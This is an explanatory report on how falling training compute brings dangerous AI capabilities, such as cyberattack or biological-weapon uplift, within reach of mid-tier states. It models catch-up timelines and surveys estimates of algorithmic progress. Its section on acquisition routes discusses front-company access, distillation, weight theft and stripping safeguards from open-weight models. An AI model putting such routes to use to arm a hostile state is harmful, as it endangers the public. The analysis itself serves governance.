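# Falling compute requirements and when dangerous AI capabilities come within reach of mid-tier states

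## Compute, fixed capabilities and mid-tier states

The computing power needed to build an AI system of a given ability falls every year as developers find training methods that reach the same result with fewer calculations. Chips also deliver more calculation per dollar. An ability that only the richest companies can produce one year therefore comes within reach of smaller firms, universities and poorer states some years later. This is good news for most abilities, but it is a security problem when the ability is skilled cyberattack or help with a biological weapon and the state is Russia, Iran or North Korea, which all have far less computing power than the United States or China.

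### Training, inference and the FLOP

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and a computer compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Developers repeat this across trillions of words. Pre-training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Post-training then refines the model with worked examples and with rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, during which the weights do not change.

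Both consume compute, the field's short word for computing power. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second, confusingly, measures the speed of a chip; training compute is a total.) A common rule of thumb for the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each word and D is the number of tokens, meaning words or fragments of words, in the training data. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the correction takes about four more. Inference needs only the two. A hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data would therefore take about 2×10^25 FLOP to train, while a 1,000-token answer from it would take about 4×10^14, one fifty-billionth as much. A single answer is cheap. Thousands of copies working day and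 night are not, and that is why having a model and having the compute to run it at scale are separate questions.

More training compute has meant more capable models because it lets developers train larger models on more data, and both reduce the prediction error (the "loss") in a fairly regular way. To predict text very well, a model needs grammar, facts, and eventually something like the logic of the program or proof in the text. Bengio and colleagues attribute the past decade's advances largely to bigger training runs. More recently, they add, developers have gained more from post-training and from letting models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

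### GPT-4 as a yardstick

GPT-4 is a convenient reference point because it was clearly the strongest model on the market when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training it took about 2×10^25 FLOP. Analysts measure mixed stocks of chips in "H100-equivalents", using Nvidia's H100 chip as the standard unit. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40% of that. On those assumptions, training GPT-4 would take roughly 6,400 H100s running for 90 days.

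Frontier models, the most capable at a given date, now generally take more compute, though less than many outsiders had assumed. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10^26 FLOP each, and in many cases far less, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These included models that had advanced the frontier. The figure includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Some of the year's models may have taken more. In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, an informed outsider, guesses 3×10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and about 1.5×10^27 for the larger model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

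| Training run | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | H100s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 2×10^25 | 1 | 6,400 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 | under 5 | under 32,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3×10^26 | 15 | 96,000 |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5×10^27 | 75 | 480,000 |

Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and pre-training loss, which measures prediction error, is not much better. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Charts in the article, which 机器之心 summarises, show that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pre-training loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores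 12 points below it.

Legislators still use the FLOP count because developers know it before the model exists. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). GPT-4's training compute falls between the two thresholds, and McCandlish argues that the higher one alone can miss some strong models.

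### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

A fixed capability is a level of ability that stays constant as the technology improves, such as writing code as well as GPT-4 did in March 2023 or finding a working attack on a particular kind of software. Researchers usually define the level by a test score. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, reports that training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell because both hardware price-performance (the operations a dollar buys) and algorithmic efficiency (the performance a developer gets from a given number of operations) rose.

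The cost of frontier models can rise while the cost of a fixed capability falls, because the frontier is a different model each year. Leading developers put their savings into larger training runs and increase their spending as well. If, to use invented numbers, the cost of GPT-4's level of ability halved every year while the leading company doubled its spending, then after three years that level would cost an eighth as much and the company's budget would be eight times as large, enough to pay for it 64 times over. Heim and Pilz call the cheaper access to a given capability the access effect and the leader's advance the performance effect. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

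Anthropic's disclosure complicates this picture a little. Kaplan holds that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capability, so much so that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. But compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, in Kaplan's view, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use so much of it. The final run looks affordable for a poorer state, but the methods that make it affordable took a great deal of compute to discover, and companies do not have to publish them.

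### How unevenly the world's compute is divided

A mid-tier state has substantial technical capacity but a small fraction of the compute of the United States or China. Russia and Iran clearly qualify, given their engineers, universities and weapons industries. North Korea qualifies because of its weapons programmes and hackers, despite its weak economy. France, Japan and the United Kingdom would qualify on compute alone, but they can buy chips openly, and few people worry about them acquiring dangerous AI capabilities.

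According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which has the most recent country shares, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined. The American share is growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the compute because many of its chips are weaker models.

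Large facilities are even more concentrated. China had three of the 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026, according to Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated frontier training compute to August 2026 in a chart by the commentator Dror Poleg.

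These shares need careful reading. Epoch AI bases its import estimates on customs records, which track smuggled chips poorly, and it separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. Its older count of large chip clusters, from May 2025, gave China 15%, but the difference between the two figures does not show that China's share fell, because one counts clusters and the other counts chips. A machine's location also does not determine who uses it. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), many large systems are open to remote customers through cloud services, so a state with few chips at home may be able to rent some abroad.

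A mid-tier state's ability to train a given model depends on how much compute it has, rather than on its share of the world's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. The 6,400 H100s of the GPT-4 calculation are about one part in 2,700 of that stock. At that rate of growth, a state that keeps the same number of chips loses some 70% of its world share every year and falls far behind the leaders. But its ability to train a model of GPT-4's size does not shrink, and as methods improve, the same chips will produce a better model.

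### Three routes to a capability

A state can train its own model, download an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy, run and modify), or gain access to a model that its owner keeps closed. Each route has different obstacles, so a policy that blocks one may not affect another.

Falling compute requirements most directly affect a state's ability to train models domestically. The main bottleneck is having enough good chips working together for months, followed by data and engineers. Bengio and colleagues report that methods for spreading a training run across several sites have made developers somewhat less dependent on a single huge facility. These methods help an actor whose chips are in different places, but the actor still needs enough chips.

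A state that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training one. It depends instead on the developer, who decides what level of capability to release and when. After that, the state is limited by its inference compute. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that it can run where no company is monitoring it. An export ban on chips cannot stop the download, though it can restrict how many copies a state runs.

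A mid-tier state could gain the capabilities of a closed model in several ways. The simplest is to pay for access, perhaps through a front company. The state then needs no chips of its own because the provider runs the model, but the provider can monitor the state's use, refuse dangerous requests and close the account.

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The student may need few examples; according to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have got good results with as few as 1,000. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly fine-tuned its V3 model on outputs of its R1 model for about $10,000. That figure excludes the cost of pre-training V3, which is the expensive part. A state using distillation still needs a decent base model and enough access to the teacher. Because the student learns to imitate the teacher,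 distillation alone cannot take anyone past the frontier.

A state that stole a model's weights would get the whole model at once. It would first have to get past the developer's security, and it would then need chips to run the model, just as it would if it had downloaded the weights. Anthropic evidently thinks the security of its own weights needs more work. 机器之心 reports that the company gave this work, along with alignment research, as a reason for delaying its next pre-training run by at least six weeks.

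### Dangerous capabilities and fixed thresholds

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause mass harm if misused, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent in a competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Heim and Pilz expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, because these abilities require high performance, and then to spread. They allow for exceptions, such as a specialised model that predicts how viral proteins interact with a host. Such a model might help a weapons programme without needing much training compute, so the falling cost of large models would be irrelevant to it.

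A state can reach a dangerous capability without keeping up with the leaders in AI, because the capability is a fixed threshold. If a certain level of skill is enough to help a team produce a pathogen, it remains enough when American models are ten times better. The leaders' progress matters only to the extent that they use it for defence, which is more feasible in some fields than in others. Better models can find and repair software flaws before weaker models exploit them, so the level of skill that makes a cyberattack dangerous may rise over time. Heim and Pilz warn that in biotechnology the attacker may have a large advantage even against defenders with better models.

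No one yet knows how many FLOP such a threshold corresponds to. GPT-4 serves only as a measure of cost, and the threshold may lie well above it, though the compute needed to reach it will fall as methods improve. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov calculates that if Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP, and the training methods that arrived in 2026 cut the compute needed by about a factor of three, then a developer with those methods could match it with 10^26 FLOP. By the table's figures, that is about 32,000 H100s for 90 days instead of 96,000.

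## The access effect and the performance effect

If better training methods let a latecomer match Claude Fable 5.0 with a third of the compute, Anthropic can use the same methods with its whole budget to build something stronger. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), published at the AAAI conference in 2025, presents a small formal model based on this fact. The model's curves are conceptual and not based on measurements. The model is useful because it separates the date on which a poorer actor gets a capability from the size of the leader's advantage on that date, which people easily confuse.

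### From dollars to performance

Suppose a developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, converts the money into a budget of b operations:

b = f_h(i)

Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into a trained system with performance p:

p = f_a(b)

Substituting one equation into the other gives performance directly from money:

p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

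The combined function f_c is compute efficiency. Since f_h and f_a both improve, the same spending yields a higher p each year.

Performance here means a quantity that training improves directly, such as the error in predicting unseen text. A capability is something a person can do with the finished system, such as finding a flaw in a program. Pilz and colleagues assume that a capability appears once performance passes some threshold, and they note that it may appear abruptly even though performance improves smoothly.

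On a graph of performance against spending, f_c is a rising curve that each year's improvements shift up and to the left. The access effect is the leftward shift, which lowers the cost of reaching a given performance. The performance effect is the upward shift, which raises the performance achievable on a given budget. Both effects describe the same movement of the curve, so they occur together as long as the curve is still rising.

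GPT-3 is a rough real-world example of both effects. Training it cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020, according to figures collected by Pilz and colleagues. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By 2023, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) introduced the two effects in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, for data rather than compute. They found it only partly right that firms with little data would catch up once AI systems could learn from less of it, because the systems of data-rich firms would improve too. One of their examples of a harmful access effect is fake video. A technique that needs thousands of hours of footage of its victim threatens few people, but by 2020 one system needed as few as 32 frames.

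Tucker and colleagues also distinguish efficiency gains that multiply everyone's data from gains that add a fixed amount, and the same distinction applies to compute. If a new method triples the value of every operation, a developer with ten times its rival's compute still has ten times as much effective compute. A fixed addition worth $100 million of training would double the resources of a developer with $100 million but add only 1% to those of a developer with $10 billion. Better chips and methods mostly multiply what developers have, while a downloadable model is closer to a fixed addition, so released weights change the result of the calculation that follows.

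### Three budgets and one threshold

This example has three hypothetical actors: a leading company that can spend $1 billion on a training run, a mid-tier state that can spend $100 million, and a small group that can spend $10 million. A dangerous capability costs $1 billion to reach today, so only the company has it. Compute efficiency improves by a factor of 3.9 each year, with a factor of 3 from algorithms and 1.3 from hardware. These rates are close to published estimates.

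After t years the capability costs $1 billion divided by 3.9^t. An actor whose budget is R times too small today therefore has to wait

T = ln R / ln 3.9

years. The state (R = 10) waits about 1.7 years and the group (R = 100) about 3.4. The table gives each actor's effective compute, here including the gain from cheaper hardware, as a multiple of what the capability requires.

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Company, always $1 billion | Company, spending triples yearly | State, $100 million | Group, $10 million |
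|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 | $256 million | 3.9 | 12 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| 1.7 | $100 million | 10 | 64 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3.4 | $10 million | 100 | 4,100 | 10 | 1 |

When the state reaches the dangerous capability, the company has ten times the effective compute it started with, at the same spending. Its billion dollars now buys about 1.6 times as many operations, and each operation achieves as much as 6.4 did at the start. In Heim and Pilz's illustration, the leader has already found a more dangerous capability Y by the time the second actor reaches dangerous capability X.

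The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so cutting the state's budget from $100 million to $50 million would add only six months. The delay would be the same if the state had $100 million but paid twice the normal price for smuggled chips.

In practice, leading companies increase their spending. Based on the figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI's spending on its largest training run nearly tripled each year. If the company in the example does the same, its advantage over the state grows from 10-fold to 64-fold by the time the state arrives, and to about 410-fold by the time the group does. But their arrival dates don't change, because the formula for T doesn't include the company's spending.

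The company's spending growth does lengthen the state's wait for later capabilities. If the company's spending stayed constant, the state would always trail it by 1.7 years. If the company triples its spending every year, the state needs 3.5 years from now to reach the level the company reaches in one year, and 5.3 years to reach the level the company reaches in two. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different growth rates and gets nearly the same result. It finds that a developer on a fixed budget moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the leader's speed.

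### Unequal access to new methods

The example assumes that the state gets every improvement on the same day as the company, which is too favorable to the state. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secret methods then spread through leaks, employees who change jobs and independent discovery by rivals. Some leading companies also design their own chips and probably pay less for them than outside customers do.

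*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to measure how much of the progress is secret, using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It regressed each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, on its training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Methods mattered much more among models trained with less compute, and some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as small developers typically did. For the smallest model that could pass a modest score, shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to the fall in compute.

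Private know-how seems to matter most at the compute levels where a mid-tier state would be working, which would put a latecomer at a disadvantage. The estimates are rough, though. The compute figures for large closed models are outsiders' guesses, and the paper leaves out reasoning models. It also counts good data and the use of a stronger teacher model as part of a company's "secret sauce", so distillation may explain some of the advantage. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress now drives most of the growth in capability suggests that secret methods have become more important at the frontier too.

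Scale can also make access to algorithmic progress unequal, even when no one keeps methods secret. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many of the important improvements help mainly in large training runs. Developers who scaled up along the frontier became tens of thousands of times more efficient, while those who kept their training runs small saw algorithmic progress at a rate much closer to that of hardware. A method that works well at large scale may even look useless in a small experiment, so a developer with little compute would have trouble discovering it.

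*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers an explanation that is less discouraging for small developers. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were working on large runs. If they faced a lasting shortage of compute, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A state under export controls would have a strong incentive to look for such methods.

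The waiting times in the example are very sensitive to all this.

| What the follower gets | Yearly efficiency gain | State arrives after | Group arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new methods and better chips | 3.9 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| All new methods, no better chips | 3.0 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Half of algorithmic progress (√3 a year), better chips | 2.25 | 2.8 years | 5.7 years |
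| Algorithmic progress only as fast as hardware, better chips | 1.7 | 4.4 years | 8.8 years |
| No new methods, better chips | 1.3 | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |

Losing access to better chips delays the state by only about five months, provided it can still buy the older kind at the old price, while losing access to new methods delays it by seven years. Export controls can cause a longer delay than the one in the second row, because they also limit how many chips a state gets and raise what it pays. But the formula treats these effects as a smaller budget, and the budget enters only through its logarithm.

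### Data, released weights and ceilings

Pilz and colleagues assume that every actor has enough training data. They cite a forecast that developers might exhaust high-quality text by 2026 if they kept scaling up. Such a shortage would slow the leader first, since the largest runs need the most text. A follower aiming at an old threshold could use the methods and amount of data that sufficed before. But if only the leaders held the data that a capability requires, a follower with enough compute could still fail to reach it.

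The example also assumes that actors use only the models they train themselves. Once somebody releases a model that passes the threshold, T is irrelevant to anyone who can download that model. If the release comes six months from now, the state and the group both have the capability in six months, despite the tenfold difference between their budgets. T is also irrelevant to actors who steal such a model or pay for access to it.

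A performance ceiling shrinks the leader's advantage but does not change when followers reach a given capability. Classifiers of handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and hardly anyone benefits from a better one. Ceilings can also be practical. A voice-controlled device that accepts a fixed set of commands does not become more useful when its software learns rare words. Near a ceiling, the performance effect fades while the access effect continues, so followers close in on a leader who has little left to gain.

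There is no sign of a general ceiling yet. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models (models that have only been pre-trained) on a fixed sample of its own code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pre-training still delivers gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the decline in loss has sped up, from about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026 to a rate of about 0.156 a year since then.

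### The "meek models" argument

Even without a hard ceiling, the leader's advantage may shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns to compute diminish so strongly that cheap ("meek") models will end up nearly as good as the best ones. The three researchers, at MIT, start from a published scaling law for the loss L of a model trained with C operations:

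L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable. Ten times as much compute cuts the rest of the error by 30%, so each tenfold increase reduces the error by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a developer who spends $1,000 on training every year with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 annually. Both benefit from better algorithms (2.8 times a year) and hardware (1.4 times), which together give 3.92. With growing spending as well, the leader's effective compute rises 14-fold a year. If C₀ is the starting compute, about 10^20 FLOP, the gap in loss after t years is

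1070 × (3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − 1070 × (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the leader's shrinks faster, so the gap widens at first and narrows later. With these numbers, it peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten the leader is spending about $340 million, and by year twenty about $110 trillion, roughly the yearly output of the world economy. The leader would therefore have to stop scaling long before the curves met, which would help the followers.

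The timing depends heavily on the scaling law's exponent. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, Gundlach and colleagues find that the gap keeps widening for about ten years. Their check against real models is inconclusive. Among commercial models at a fixed price of $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had been closing in on the best models overall. But when they sorted models by number of parameters, a crude stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing. The comparison by price is better evidence about who can afford to run a good model than about who can train one.

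### What a small difference in loss is worth

A small gap in loss can hide a large gap in ability, as Gundlach and colleagues concede. Only a tiny share of ordinary text involves arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic gains a new ability but barely improves its average loss. The same is presumably true of exploit code and virology. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their argument holds for models trained by reinforcement learning or on synthetic data, since these models no longer just approximate a fixed body of human text.

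OpenAI's figures give the reply some force. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats loss as the best guide to progress in AI and proposes it as a common yardstick for safety standards. According to the summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics was at about 0.76. A difference of 0.15 thus separates GPT-4 from a system that does research mathematics. (These values come from OpenAI's own code and cannot be set directly against the 0.20 and 0.09 of the MIT formula, which concern general text.)

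Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models, evidently because developers had improved post-training. A follower that did not know the newer post-training methods could therefore match the leader's loss and remain less capable, while one that learned them could become considerably more capable without a larger pre-training run.

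Errors also compound over a long task. Tucker and colleagues note that when a system's reliability rises from 99% to 99.9%, the average number of tasks it completes before its first error rises from 99 to 999. Suppose a cyberattack takes 200 steps and any mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would succeed in 13% of attempts, and one with 99.9% reliability would succeed in 82%, though the two would look almost equal on a test of single steps. Real attackers can often recover from a mistake, which would reduce the gap in success rates.

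Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the "meek models" paper, have since turned this into a general result. If a measure of performance has an upper limit, as an exam score does, the scores of a developer with a growing budget and one with a fixed budget converge in the long run. If it has no upper limit, they generally converge only when performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate grows much faster than that, so the developer with the growing budget stays ahead on this measure. But the two developers converge on the error rate per step, even though task length is roughly its inverse, so whether the one with the fixed budget seems to be catching up depends on the measure.

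The gap may not matter at all for a dangerous capability with a fixed threshold. Fogelson and colleagues' examples are reliably reproducing a software vulnerability and guiding a novice through key steps towards a biological weapon. The access effect is enough to bring these within a rival's reach, and limits on its compute only delay it as long as its chips and methods keep improving. Other abilities have no natural stopping point, including how many targets an attacker can hit, how fast it can attack and how well it can adapt when defenders respond. In these, the biggest spender can keep its advantage, and compute controls can help preserve it.

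## Measured rates of decline in the compute needed

The calculations above assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold each year. Researchers estimate that rate mostly from existing models, using each model's training compute, release date and some measure of performance to work out how much less compute later developers needed for the same performance. The data are thin because companies often don't disclose training compute, and most tests become useless within a year or two as the best models get nearly everything right. The error bars in the studies collected by a 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

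### Early estimates

The first measurements concerned image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown (2020), at OpenAI, re-implemented 15 popular open-source models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, which won the main image-recognition contest in 2012, had fallen 44-fold. Over seven years, that is a fall by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) later estimated the rate in the same field at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5, according to Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*.

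The standard figure for language models comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, summarised in Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The paper fitted an equation relating prediction error to model size, training data and release date, using 231 models released between 2012 and 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, usually rounded to three.

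The equation assumes that all developers at a given date have equally good methods, but they don't. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high, or could make it too low. One of the paper's researchers, who wrote the *Gradient Updates* essay, calls the objection potentially devastating.

Two other estimates seem to support the figure of three, though the agreement is weaker than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares that figure with a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a result of about three from *The Price of Progress* by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). The halving times are 8 months for the 2024 paper, 6 for Amodei's guess and 7½ for Gundlach and colleagues' result. Amodei gave no derivation, and while the 2024 paper concerns pre-training,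 Gundlach and colleagues measured the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

### A single scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the short life of tests by joining 38 of them into one scale. Their data consist of 1,324 scores by 179 models, and they assume that the score of a model on a benchmark follows

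score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, a computer can find the values of C, D and α that fit all the scores best, and models that never took the same test become comparable. GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gain about 0.55 a year.

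To get from capability to compute, Ho and colleagues use a second equation:

C = k × ln F + b

Here F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Later models have usually had both more compute and better methods, so it is hard to tell how much credit each deserves. The paper's solution is to estimate k within families of models that share a recipe and differ in size. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each), and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier of capability, b then rises by 0.297 a year. For C to stay the same, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, and so the compute needed falls by a factor of

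e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

a year. The exponential makes this very sensitive to k. LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year and LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and nobody has explained why LLaMA 3.1 is so different. Counting the statistical uncertainty in each family, the range is 1 to 50.

That calculation follows the most capable models. The paper also follows the models with the highest b at each date, which get the most out of their compute whether or not they are the most capable. Measured this way, progress is a factor of about 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40. A poorer developer would want to copy these efficient models, so the second figure is arguably more relevant to a mid-tier state.

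On the same numbers, a developer whose compute never grows would gain about 0.3 a year, a little more than half the pace of the frontier. GPT-5 is 1.05 above GPT-4, so on the central estimate a developer with GPT-4's training compute and the best current methods would reach GPT-5's level about three and a half years after GPT-4, in the autumn of 2026.

As a check, Ho and colleagues looked directly at how the compute needed for similar capability fell over time. They sorted models into overlapping capability bands 0.3 wide, then fitted a line in each band through the first model and the later ones that set a new low for compute. The ten bands gave yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. The two bands with the most capable models gave only 2-fold. They reasonably consider this method unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4,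 performed about as well and took a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating naively from that pair gives a 240-million-fold improvement in a year.

Two other checks give results on either side of the main one. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of from model families, gives 2.7 times a year for the most capable models and 3.5 times for the most efficient ones, but this method counts some of the gains from better algorithms as gains from compute. A single regression on compute and release date gives 20 times a year.

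### Catching up and moving the frontier

All these studies mix two quantities that can differ. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) separates them. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after it is first reached. Frontier progress is how far improved methods advance the most capable models when compute stays fixed. Measuring frontier progress requires estimating, for example, how much compute 2023 methods would have needed to match a 2025 model, and no one builds such a model to find out. Measuring catch-up progress requires only release dates, scores and compute estimates.

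Scher used capability scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index averages ten benchmarks, for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of twelve score levels, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached the level with less compute than any model that had reached it before. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed each year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives a 57-fold fall, which would halve the compute needed every two months.

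The higher figure, a weighted average of 57-fold a year, depends heavily on a single level. At a score of 45, six models released within seven months of 2025 imply a 30,000-fold fall a year, and leaving that level out lowers the average to about 25-fold. Scher puts little trust in the exact numbers and, taking the other literature into account, expects a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

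Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the first models to reach a given capability level sometimes used compute inefficiently. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with large amounts of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. Scher reran the analysis without these two models and still got a median of 16, though the average fell to 44. Shah conceded that the two models did not explain the result.

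Shah's other complaints have held up better. The method is fragile, since it gives results from 2 to 30,000. Later developers also tune their models more closely to the tests, and they use reasoning training, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference. Shah nonetheless agreed that three times a year is too low for catch-up. Their forecasts for the year to September 2026 were close. Shah expected the training compute needed for a score of 65 to fall about 13-fold, from 3.8×10^24 to about 3×10^23 FLOP.

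There are good reasons for catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower can train on the outputs of the model it is trying to match, knows that the goal is attainable, and may know roughly how the leader got there. On the other hand, extra compute may improve frontier models only a little, in which case better methods matter a great deal there too. The catch-up rate measures the access effect, so it is the better guide to when a mid-tier state reaches an old capability. But part of that rate depends on having a stronger model to learn from, so a lower rate applies to a state working entirely alone.

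| Estimate for language models | Fixed level | Yearly fall in training compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 paper | Prediction error | 3 times | 1.5–64 (updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 38 benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | 38 benchmarks | 9 times | 3–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, matched models | 38 benchmarks | 10 times | 2–400 |
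| Ho and colleagues, single regression | 38 benchmarks | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Scher, overall view | Index of ten benchmarks | 20 times | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 essay | All training, including post-training | 10 times | 2–50 |

Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the decline in the compute needed at a factor of 2 to 6 a year. This range includes the older estimates and the main Rosetta Stone result, but not the catch-up figures.

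### Why the estimates differ

Studies that use prediction error miss most of what happens after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of o3's lead over GPT-4o. The table in Epoch AI's essay includes a rough estimate that the first reasoning models brought a tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests. Even benchmark studies capture such gains only partly, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for post-training.

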